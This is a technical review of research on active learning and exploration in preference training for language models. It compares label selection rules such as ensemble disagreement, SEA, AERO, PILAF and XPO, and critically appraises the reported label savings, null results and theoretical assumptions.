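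These results are the best evidence among the DPO studies that a better rule can beat random selection on a changing pool. But Lin and colleagues show the gains only in graphs, measure them on just 100 prompts per task, and use the same reward model to label the training pairs and judge the policy. Their comparison with Das and colleagues' rule is less useful because the version they tested did not generate new responses as the policy changed, so a lead over it could come from fresher responses as well as from better selection.

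Lin and colleagues prove that the error in the reward gap is at most a multiple of the score, but their proof covers very wide networks with a simpler design than the transformers used in language models. They acknowledge that one step of the argument remains unproven for transformers.

### Results on pools that do not follow the policy

In an early test, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that none of three selection rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection over five runs. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 human labels from a fixed pool of summary comparisons. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that the rule scored highest. The three rules were the prediction closest to even odds, the most disagreement within an ensemble, and Thompson sampling.

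Gleave and Irving considered whether the selection rules, the uncertainty estimates or the data were at fault. To test the estimates, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model whose probabilities they knew exactly. Larger ensembles did only slightly better. Disagreement among members explained about 6% of the variation in error with three members and at most 13% with 42. They suggested that thousands of members might be enough.

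The comparisons may all have been about equally informative. There was also little room for improvement, since a model of the same size trained on the entire pool matched the human choice on only about 62% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, also start with a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses. They call one version of their method online because it requests labels one at a time, but the responses never change. The method applies a D-optimal rule to features from the policy's last layer. They prove that the error in the predicted log-odds of each preference shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. Their proof assumes fixed features, as Das and colleagues' does, and sufficiently varied prompts. They also report good results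 with language models, but because the pool is fixed, these results don't show how well the rule works under drift.

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) falls between these fixed pools and a changing one. Before preference training began, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model rated a few selected responses from 0 to 5, and Chen and colleagues used those ratings to train a second model to rate the rest. The second model's highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt formed a training pair for DPO. The pool came from the policy being trained, but the study had only one round, so no drift could occur.

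Their selection rules are based on variety rather than uncertainty. They pick responses or prompts so that every item in the pool is close to a chosen one in the model's internal representation. The gains over random selection were small. With 1,700 ratings, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, rose by 1.18 points under random selection and by 1.24 and 1.33 under the two active versions, with a spread of about 0.6 points across nine runs for each. With 1,200 ratings, random selection did best on AlpacaEval 2. On one version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the active versions led by 0.26 to 0.38 points with 1,700 ratings.

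Most of the benefit in that study came from using ratings to train a judge. With 1,700 ratings, training the policy through the judge raised scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and that version of MMLU by at least one point, while training the policy directly on the ratings raised them by less than 0.1 points. More ratings did not always help. Under random selection, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.42 points with 1,200 ratings to 0.86 with 4,800, even though the judge became more accurate.

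The next table compares the studies by the source of their pools. Only the last three have pools that changed with the policy.

| Study | Source of the pool | Does the pool follow the policy? | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing summaries | No | 4,096 from people | No rule significantly better than random |
| Kveton and colleagues | Fixed pairs of responses | No | At most one per prompt | Proof that error shrinks with more labels |
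| Chen and colleagues | Starting policy, one round | No | 400 to 4,800 ratings from a GPT model | Small, inconsistent gains over random |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Latest policy, every round | Yes | 512 or 768 from GPT-4 | Gains over random of about 1 to 6 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Latest policy, every round | Yes | 50 per round from a reward model | Higher average reward than random |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy, throughout | Yes | About 10,000 from reward models or GPT-5 | No consistent gain over random |

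The figure of 10,000 follows from Oh and colleagues' training settings: 625 steps with 64 pairs each, and four uses of every pair.

### What could explain the null result?

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models have already learned most of what they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. If that is right, the current policy's responses would contain plenty of useful comparisons, and a random sample would do as well as a carefully chosen one.

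If all pairs were equally useful, choosing particular ones would do no harm. That could explain a tie with random selection, but not why active selection sometimes finished about 20 points behind. In those runs, the selection rule probably picked pairs that were less useful than average.

Several parts of its design could explain this. Late in training, the pairs with the widest gaps may mostly be ones the policy already ranks correctly. Keeping only high-entropy prompts also narrows the range of topics the policy trains on. Length could matter too, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token adds 200 to the entropy estimate before averaging. A 20-token response with an average of −3 adds only 60, even though its tokens were harder to predict on average. Unless the method corrects for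 this, it favours prompts that call for long answers.

Poor uncertainty estimates are a convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, but they don't directly explain Oh and colleagues' newer result, because that method uses no ensemble. They remain a problem for selection rules that rely on ensemble disagreement. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) responds to biased estimates by selecting for both uncertainty and difference from the prompts already chosen. Its experiments used existing datasets of summary preferences, so they don't test this combination on a changing pool.

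The choice of selection rule is the most plausible explanation for the mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that Muldrew and colleagues' rule could do worse than random selection and that a different rule did better. *Active Reward Modeling* recommends pairs with moderate reward gaps, which conflicts with rules that pick the widest gaps. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, use the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk. Asghari and colleagues select pairs by disagreement and report large gains with the current policy's responses, while Melikidze and colleagues test uncertainty-based rules on responses from other models. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method and that rules based on diversity or several criteria might behave differently.

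Oh and colleagues may also have missed an early benefit, because they compared policies after about 10,000 labels. In Muldrew and colleagues' film-review task, the lead over random selection fell from 6 points with 256 labels to 2 points with 768. An early advantage might matter to a developer who can afford only a few hundred labels, but its disappearance would not explain why active selection ended up behind.

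The effect of model size is harder to assess. Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, which fits the idea that stronger models have less to gain. Oh and colleagues tested no models above seven billion parameters and leave open what would happen at 70 billion or more.

They also note that their tasks did not include writing code or long chains of reasoning. Random pairs could be much less useful for those tasks. If 5% of a policy's attempts at a problem are correct, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect attempt, so a rule that finds those pairs could improve much more on random selection.

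## How much has uncertainty-guided exploration saved in online training?

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind, where an online algorithm by Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline one that used 200,000. The online algorithm selected the pairs on which an ensemble of reward heads disagreed most for labeling. But part of the saving comes from training online and would also have occurred with randomly chosen pairs.

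### Four ways to spend the same labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, all starting from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy.

| Algorithm | Who writes the labelled responses | Which pair goes to the labeller | Affirmative nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | No |
| Periodic | A new policy every 400 batches | Two random responses | No |
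| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | Yes |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two out of 16 with the most disagreement | Yes |

The last two algorithms differ almost only in how they select pairs to label, so the difference in their performance is the gain from selection. The information-directed one also computes its main reward estimate with a small neural network instead of a single linear layer, but the other algorithms did no better when given one. Its ensemble affects the policy's training only by choosing which pairs to label.

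### How the ensemble picks a pair

The ensemble is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, the epistemic index Z, and gives a response a different score for each value of Z. At Z = 0, the network returns its main estimate, which is used to train the policy. Each value from 1 to 100 corresponds to one member of the ensemble.

Each member adds the outputs of a small prior network, which keeps its random starting weights throughout training, and a small differential network, which learns from the labels. Suppose the labels imply that one response is better than another by 1 point. If one member's prior network outputs a gap of 0.8, its differential network learns to add 0.2. If another member's prior network outputs a gap of −0.5, its differential network learns to add 1.5. Both members then predict a gap of 1 point. On a kind of response that no label has covered, the differential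 networks have learned no such corrections, so the members' predictions still differ because of their random priors.

In each round, all 100 members score the 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts. For each prompt, the rule picks the pair whose predicted probabilities have the greatest variance.

Training the reward model on the 64 labels first updates the main estimate's head and the shared network. The shared network then stays fixed while each of the 100 differential networks trains on the same labels. The ensemble therefore represents uncertainty about how to score a response from its features, but not about the features themselves. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

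In one of the paper's examples of what the rule picks, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would show only a preference about wording. The examples come from the ensemble before any training, when its members were still random functions of the response's features. At that stage the rule can only favour responses with different features, so it behaves like a diversity rule. As labels arrive and the ensemble learns how a difference affects preference, the rule stops picking pairs for that difference.

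### From labels to policy

The policy never learns from a label directly. For a pair of responses, y and y′, it learns from the reward model's predicted probability p that y would win. The update pushes the log-probability of y up or down in proportion to

p − 1/2

A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2, and its partner, scored in the reverse order, gets −0.2.

For each of the 64 labelled prompts, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16 responses, each in both orders. It also trains on four ordered pairs for each of 64 new prompts, again chosen by predicted reward. This gives 512 ordered pairs for every 64 labels, and only a quarter of them come from labelled pairs. The selection rule can therefore pick the most informative pairs for the reward model, while the policy learns mainly from pairs with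 a clear difference in predicted reward.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a separate reward model, as DPO does. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm with a reward model.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, with the win rate dropping steeply as training went on. A developer can keep a copy of the policy from before the drop or lower the learning rate to delay it. In the DeepMind experiments, both remedies gave a worse policy than a third one, the affirmative nudge, which adds a small positive constant ε to every push:

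p − 1/2 + ε

The paper doesn't give the value of ε. If it were 0.05, the pushes in the example would change from +0.2 and −0.2 to +0.25 and −0.15. Two evenly matched responses would each get a push of +0.05 instead of 0.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works, and the mathematics makes it a little surprising. If the responses were an exact random sample from the policy, the nudge would cancel out on average, because

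E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The policy draws each token from its five most likely options, so the nudge raises the probability of those options at the expense of all the others. If the responses were sampled from the policy's full distribution, the nudge would have no effect on average. A likely explanation is that the nudge counteracts a side effect of negative pushes. Making a bad response less probable moves probability to other responses, including strange ones that the policy has never sampled and no labeller has seen. The nudge would pull the policy back towards text it already gives high probability. It might also make the outputs less varied, though the paper has no measurements of that.

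### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four algorithms in one graph but state no values for periodic training or for online training with random pairs. They write that the other three algorithms do much better than offline training and that the information-directed one stands out. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly describes periodic training and online training with random pairs as algorithms that "help but do not close the gap."

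Online training with random pairs must therefore need somewhere between 20,000 and 200,000 labels to reach the win rate in the headline comparison. If it needs 60,000, going online cut the labels by a factor of 3.3, and choosing the pairs cut them by a further factor of 3. If it needs 150,000, the factors are 1.3 and 7.5. The two factors multiply to ten in both cases, so choosing the pairs could have reduced the labels by roughly tenfold at most. The true reduction is smaller, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much smaller.

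The gain from going online doesn't come from fresh labels alone either. The online algorithms also have the nudge, and they train the policy on 512 ordered pairs per batch, compared with 128 for the offline algorithm. The online pairs include the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline pairs are random. But the offline algorithm had one advantage, since its final policy was the saved version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 test prompts.

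Periodic training can't help explain the result at 20,000 labels. Its first round uses 25,600 labels, all on the starting policy's responses, so until that round ends it is the same as offline training.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that a million labels would do as much for the information-directed algorithm as a billion would for offline training. No one has run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

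w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the algorithms, and the paper does not report them. The curve equals 50% when n = a and approaches 100% as labels accumulate. The remaining losses shrink faster when b is larger.

Setting two such curves equal shows how the projected saving grows. If the information-directed algorithm has constants a₁ and b₁ and the offline one a₀ and b₀, then the number of offline labels m that gives the same win rate as n information-directed labels is

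m = a₀(n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀)

The two published comparisons, 20,000 labels against 200,000 and a million against a billion, imply that b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. The projected gain at a million labels is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, it would be about 230-fold if the ratio were 1.8 and about 3,500-fold if the ratio were 2.5.

The training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each. The projection therefore extends the information-directed curve to at least five times as many labels as anyone collected, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. It also assumes that offline training would eventually win almost every comparison. That is doubtful because the offline reward model learns only from the starting policy's outputs, and may keep making errors on later outputs however many labels it has. If offline training levelled off early, no number of labels would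 let it catch up, and a ratio of label counts would be meaningless.

### What the result rests on

The tenfold saving was measured in a narrow setting. The simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the finished policies, so an algorithm that fit the simulator's quirks faster would score higher. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. The paper has no results from human judges or a separate benchmark. It includes a problem about walking speeds that the information-directed policy solved and the offline policy got wrong because of an algebra error, but it describes its examples as deliberately simple and extreme.

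All the experiments used a single policy size and prompts from an internal Google collection. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Besides ε, they leave out the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its recent average and the rate at which that average moves.

The Weekly Salt considers the saving within the simulator solid, but is more doubtful that the projected trend would hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger base models. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from other algorithms that also use ensembles.

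### Earlier results with a fixed language model

Two years earlier, the same group had found a roughly tenfold saving while training only the reward model, not the policy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a simulated labeller built on the larger Gemini Pro compared responses. At test time, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the reward model picked the one to give, a method called best-of-N sampling.

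They tested four ways of choosing a pair:

- **Passive** exploration took two random responses.
- **Boltzmann** exploration favoured responses with high predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty.
- **Infomax** took the pair with the greatest variance in preference probability across an ensemble of ten heads.
- **Double Thompson sampling** drew one head at random and took its favourite response, then drew another head and took that one's favourite, repeating the second draw until the two responses differed.

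Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept requesting labels for responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

The baseline was random selection from the same fixed source, so fresh outputs did not contribute to this tenfold saving. But the test favoured rules that look for good responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 responses lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The finished system had to choose among the very best responses, and double Thompson sampling used its labels on those, whereas random pairs consist mostly of middling responses.

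Tracking uncertainty also helped. For one test prompt, the simulated labeller preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the model trained with Boltzmann exploration had settled on the wrong response. The model trained with double Thompson sampling also favoured the wrong response at times, but its uncertainty range always included the right answer, and it eventually corrected itself.

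The rule that performed best at scale in 2026 is essentially infomax, whose performance faded in 2024. Training the policy could explain the reversal. When the language model is fixed, poor responses keep appearing among the candidates, and infomax can keep selecting them for labeling. As a policy learns, it stops producing them, so the pairs with the most disagreement increasingly involve good responses. The 2026 ensemble was also ten times as large. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with Thompson sampling, so either rule might be better in their setting.

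### Thompson sampling with a changing policy

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined Thompson sampling with a policy that learns after every batch. Its method, SEA, trains several small reward heads on top of a frozen network. SEA draws one head at random and selects the response from the current policy that this head scores highest. The second response is the one whose comparison with the first has the greatest variance across heads. The policy trains on the labelled pairs and on pairs labelled by the heads.

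The SEA experiments trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model providing the preference labels. SEA beat both offline training and online training with random pairs at all three sizes and with each of three training methods, including DPO. It reached the same win rates as online training with random pairs using between a fifth and a half as many labels.

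Some of this saving comes from the extra pairs that the heads labelled, which the random baseline didn't have. When Liu and colleagues removed these pairs at one billion parameters, active selection still beat random selection, and adding them improved the policy further.

They also compared selection rules within the same system. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement led to a good final policy, but SEA's mixture of likely reward and disagreement led to a better one. Double Thompson sampling produced the worst final policy of the three, although it showed labellers the best responses. Its pairs tend to contain two good responses of similar quality, which give DPO little to learn from. This problem comes from training the policy on the same pairs that go to the labeller, and the DeepMind algorithm largely avoids it.

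### A later test with an outside judge

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) cites the DeepMind paper but tests a different algorithm, closer to SEA. AERO also selects which prompts to send to the labeller. Each of its 20 reward heads votes for the response it scores highest among 20 from the current policy. When the votes are split, AERO chooses a pair of responses much as SEA does and sends it to the labeller. When the heads mostly agree, they supply the label. The cut-off between the two groups adjusts to each batch.

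The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores, adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets. An OpenAI model judged the responses, and a separate reward model supplied the training labels.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
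| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

Both ensemble methods finished ahead of random pairs with fewer labels, and scores from an outside judge are better evidence of this than a win rate from the labeller itself. The evidence is still weak in places. The scores for random pairs and everything in the last row come from single runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, random pairs reached 10.2 with 38,400 labels, then fell back. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the scores of the eight-billion-parameter policies differed little. After adjustment for style, the untrained policy scored 17.0, random pairs 17.7, SEA 15.8 and AERO 17.2, with margins of error of 1 to 2 points.

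As with SEA, the comparison with random pairs combines the effects of selection and extra machine-made labels. Singhal and colleagues tested prompt selection separately by choosing at random which prompts went to the labeller and keeping the rest of AERO the same. Over three runs on Llama-3.2-1B, sending the prompts with split votes gave a higher average win rate at every label count than sending random prompts. The heads' own labels matched the labeller's on only 76% of the pairs that AERO didn't send.

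AERO required moderately more computing. Three runs took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for random pairs, mostly because AERO generates 20 responses per prompt instead of two.

### Why did another study find no gain?

A month after the DeepMind paper came out, Oh and colleagues reported their null result, which they attribute to the current policy's responses already being informative. But the DeepMind algorithm, SEA and AERO also choose among the current policy's responses, and researchers reported gains with all three. Drawing candidates from the current policy therefore can't be enough on its own to stop other selection methods from beating random selection.

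The selection rule is the best-supported explanation for the null result. Oh and colleagues chose pairs using entropy and gaps in implicit reward instead of an ensemble. Liu and colleagues had already compared the method this rule comes from with SEA, using the same system, labeller and DPO for both. The older method saved many labels at one billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion it did almost exactly as well as random pairs, while SEA kept its lead. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, the older method learned quickly at first, but random pairs then overtook it. The null result therefore agrees with an earlier test of a similar rule and is little evidence about ensemble disagreement.

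How the policy uses the labels may also matter. In the null study, DPO trained the policy only on the selected pairs, so a poorly chosen pair harmed the policy directly, and the policy learned nothing from prompts the rule skipped. The DeepMind algorithm labels one pair for every prompt, and its reward model generalizes from those labels to other pairs. AERO trains on nearly all the prompts it doesn't send for labelling. But SEA and AERO both report gains with DPO, so using DPO doesn't by itself prevent gains.

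The experiments also differed in stability. Some policies in the null study collapsed, whereas the nudge prevented a collapse in the DeepMind experiments. Oh and colleagues also updated only a small set of adapter weights, which limits how the policy can change, but it is unclear which method that would favour.

Model size and prompts explain less of the difference in results. SEA and AERO both beat random pairs with policies of about one billion parameters, smaller than any in the null study. The DeepMind prompts covered coding, mathematics and science as well as ordinary requests, and selection might help more with such a broad mixture. But AERO's prompts came from UltraFeedback, the same collection that Oh and colleagues used for general instructions.

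## Is it better to change how the candidates are generated?

A selection rule can only pick from the responses the policy generates. If the policy gives the best answer to a prompt one time in 10,000, a sample of 16 responses contains it 0.16% of the time, and doubling the sample only raises that to 0.32%. Some researchers therefore change the sampling by distorting the policy's probabilities, taking one response from another model, or rewarding the policy for trying unusual answers.

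PILAF, the best-tested of these methods, beat both ordinary sampling and a simple selection rule. But no published experiment seems to compare it with ensemble disagreement, the selection rule with the best record for language models.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic policy

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF for DPO. It uses DPO's implicit reward, r_θ, to define two altered copies of the current policy, π_θ:

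π⁺(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) · exp(r_θ(x, y)) / Z⁺(x)

π⁻(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) · exp(−r_θ(x, y)) / Z⁻(x)

Z⁺ and Z⁻ make each set of probabilities add up to one. The optimistic copy, π⁺, amplifies the changes training has made so far. The pessimistic copy, π⁻, moves part of the way back towards the reference model.

For each prompt, the method takes one response from π⁺ and the other from π⁻ with probability

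q = Z⁺Z⁻ / (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)

and otherwise takes both from π_θ. Let Δ be the gap in implicit reward between two responses. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method changes how often that pair appears by a factor proportional to

2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ) = 1 / σ′(Δ), where σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))

The 2 comes from the ordinary draws and the exponentials come from the altered copies. Pairs with wide gaps become more common.

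The reason for wanting this particular factor lies in the gradients. Let J be what the developer really wants to maximise, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and let Δ* be the true reward gap between the two responses. The gradient of J weights each pair by Δ* − Δ, the error in the policy's estimate of the gap. The gradient of the DPO loss weights it by σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), the error in the predicted preference. For small errors,

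σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ′(Δ)(Δ* − Δ)

Ordinary sampling therefore weakens the push on wide-gap pairs by σ′(Δ), and PILAF's factor cancels this. The result is the main theorem:

∇L = −(β / Z̄) ∇J + T₂

where Z̄ is a positive constant and T₂ is an error that depends on the square of Δ* − Δ. Lowering the preference loss then raises the true objective by the steepest route, apart from that error.

Suppose the policy underestimates the gap by one point on two pairs, putting it at 0 when the true gap is 1 and at 3 when the true gap is 4. The gradient of J weights both errors equally. Under ordinary sampling, the DPO weights are 0.231 and 0.029, so the push on the first pair is almost eight times as strong. PILAF makes pairs like the second 5.5 times as common relative to pairs like the first, which cuts the ratio to about 1.4.

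The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards and their gradients are bounded. If rewards lie between −R and R, the bound on T₂ contains the factor 0.1(1 + e^(2R)), which is about 2,200 when R is 5. The theorem therefore guarantees close alignment only when the policy's implicit rewards are already nearly right.

A second theorem assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. The shortfall in J then shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. This describes how the shortfall should fall with more labels, but it doesn't give a usable label count for a policy with billions of parameters.

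The assumption of an exact fit matters. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case with a restricted set of policies in which the policy trained by online DPO with PILAF never changes from the reference model, while RLHF with a separate reward model finds a better policy.

### From the theorem to a working sampler

Calculating Z⁺ and Z⁻ would require summing over every possible response. Feng and colleagues replace both with 1, which makes q a 50/50 choice, arguing that exp(r_θ) stays close to 1 when β is small. That is doubtful at their setting of β = 0.1. A policy with a KL divergence of 25, typical of their results, has an average implicit reward of 2.5, which makes Z⁺ about 12 or more.

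However, the coin toss requires only that Z⁺Z⁻ be near 1, which is true if implicit rewards vary little between responses to the same prompt. If these rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, q should be 73% instead of 50%.

The other approximation lets the model write from π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With h_θ and h_ref as the logits of the policy and the reference model, the formulas are

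π⁺(next token) = softmax((1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref)

π⁻(next token) = softmax((1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref)

This treats the implicit reward as valid for unfinished responses too. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the policy gives the first a probability of 60% while the reference model gives it 30%. With β at 0.1, the optimistic copy gives it 63% and the pessimistic copy 57%. These small shifts add up over hundreds of tokens.

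Each response from an altered copy requires running both models. Half the pairs therefore take four model runs instead of two, so the average pair takes three, which is 1.5 times the usual sampling compute. The number of labels per pair stays the same.

### What PILAF gained

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the Skywork reward model as the simulated labeller. In iterative DPO, a form of periodic collection, they compared methods in the second round, because in the first round all implicit rewards are still zero and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. In online DPO, they collected labels at every training step. A third test also used online DPO but started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset.

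The table gives the final value of J for each method, where higher is better. Values are best compared within a column, since the starting policies differ between columns.

| Sampling method | Model runs per pair | Iterative DPO | Online DPO | Online, overfitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 | −7.93 |
| Best and worst of 8 | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 | −7.28 |
| Policy and reference model, with bonus | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 | −7.82 |
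| PILAF | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 | −6.19 |

Most of PILAF's lead over ordinary sampling comes from keeping the policy closer to the reference model. In iterative DPO, its reward was 0.36 higher and its KL divergence 10 lower. At β = 0.1, the lower divergence accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in J. In online DPO, the reward was only 0.08 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons. A developer who wants to limit drift from the reference model therefore gains more from PILAF than one who cares only about reward.

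When training started from the overfitted policy, ordinary sampling quickly increased the KL divergence while its reward gains shrank. PILAF's divergence fluctuated at first, but it ended with a higher reward and a divergence of 26, compared with 40 for ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues suspect that the altered copies helped the policy escape a poor region that it could not leave with ordinary sampling.

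The PILAF paper reports a saving of about 40% in labels and computation for iterative DPO, because PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. The saving in labels is less certain than the saving in training time, because labelling comes before training in each round and the paper includes no rerun of the round with fewer labels. It also gives no measure of variation between runs. It describes how to use PILAF with a separate reward model and PPO but tests it only with DPO.

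### A different sample or a larger one?

Best-and-worst-of-N sampling draws N ordinary responses and pairs the best with the worst. The usual form requires the labeller to judge all N. With the 30-model pool of Melikidze and colleagues, that means judging 30 responses per prompt instead of two. Feng and colleagues allowed only one comparison per prompt, so they used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses.

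The table therefore directly compares generating candidates differently with selecting from a larger ordinary sample. PILAF did better in all three settings with fewer than half the model runs. But the selection rule it was compared with chose responses by the widest gap in implicit reward. That rule had mixed results in earlier tests and did not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues left out SEA, the ensemble method based on Thompson sampling, because they estimated it would need at least six times as much computing as PILAF.

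The nearest comparison from 2026 measures reward models instead of policies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, vary both the number of candidates and the distribution they come from. They first analyse a simplified case in which the labeller picks the best of N responses and the rejected response is a separate random draw. The reward gap that a model learns between responses y and y′ then grows roughly as

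N · log(F(y) / F(y′))

where F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. If F is 0.9 for one response and 0.45 for another, this comes to 1.4 when N is 2 and 5.5 when N is 8. Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few labels. The drawback is that almost every pair now contains one of the very best responses, so the labels rarely compare two middling ones.

Tests on artificial data showed this trade-off. Larger N was better with few labelled pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 produced a reward model as accurate as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. In that test, larger N never became worse.

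The apparent fourfold saving depends on how one counts labels. Pukdee and colleagues count log₂ N comparisons to find the best of N responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which requires N − 1 comparisons in total. Finding the best of 16 for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as labelling the 8,192 ordinary pairs. Larger N saves human effort only if people can spot the best response at a glance, as they might with images, or if a model narrows the candidates first.

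Pukdee and colleagues then kept N at 4 and changed the mix of responses. The formula implies that a gap is easier to learn when more of the sampled responses fall between the two compared. Adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on safety data, presumably because mediocre answers help separate harmful from acceptable ones. Removing medium-scoring responses helped on school mathematics. Adding high-scoring responses reduced accuracy on both tasks and on general instructions.

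Training also shifts a policy's responses towards high scores, so ordinary sampling may become less informative as the policy improves. This comparison is imperfect because the test pairs stayed the same, whereas a reward model in online training has to score the policy's latest outputs. Pukdee and colleagues leave open the effect on policies and repeated training.

### Rewarding the policy for exploring

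PILAF still stays near the current policy, so it may miss an answer that the policy almost never gives. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO with ordinary sampling can fail for this reason. Their example has only two responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, the policy remains at least 1/8 short of the best achievable J for

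½ · exp(1 / (8β))

rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 but only six when β is 0.05, so the proof is a serious warning only when the KL penalty is very weak.

Their method, XPO, pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, which is known as hybrid sampling. It also adds a term to the DPO loss:

L_XPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + α Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

where L_DPO is summed over the labelled pairs, ỹᵢ is the reference model's response in pair i and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the new term makes those responses less probable, leaving more probability for others.

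Lowering the probability of familiar responses follows the principle of optimism, which is to act as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. If the optimism is justified, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the label corrects it. In the DPO formula, the best achievable value for a prompt is r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so lowering the probability of a familiar response amounts to assuming that a better one exists.

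Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√T over T labels, without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The bound still grows as e^(2R), where R is now the full range of rewards.

In a small experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 27.3 for iterative DPO. A model trained on the best and worst of eight responses scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but 23.1 on Arena-Hard, where XPO scored 27.2. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four points, so these results don't show a clear winner. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, XPO ranked second in iterative DPO and last in online DPO.

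In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) found a flaw in the theory behind optimistic exploration bonuses. The basic bonus favors reward models that give each prompt a high best achievable value. A reward model can raise that value by adding the same amount to every response's score, which changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the policy. Li, Oh and Li prove that under a KL penalty, this form of the bonus has no effect on the policy. The methods researchers use in practice include adjustments that avoid the problem.

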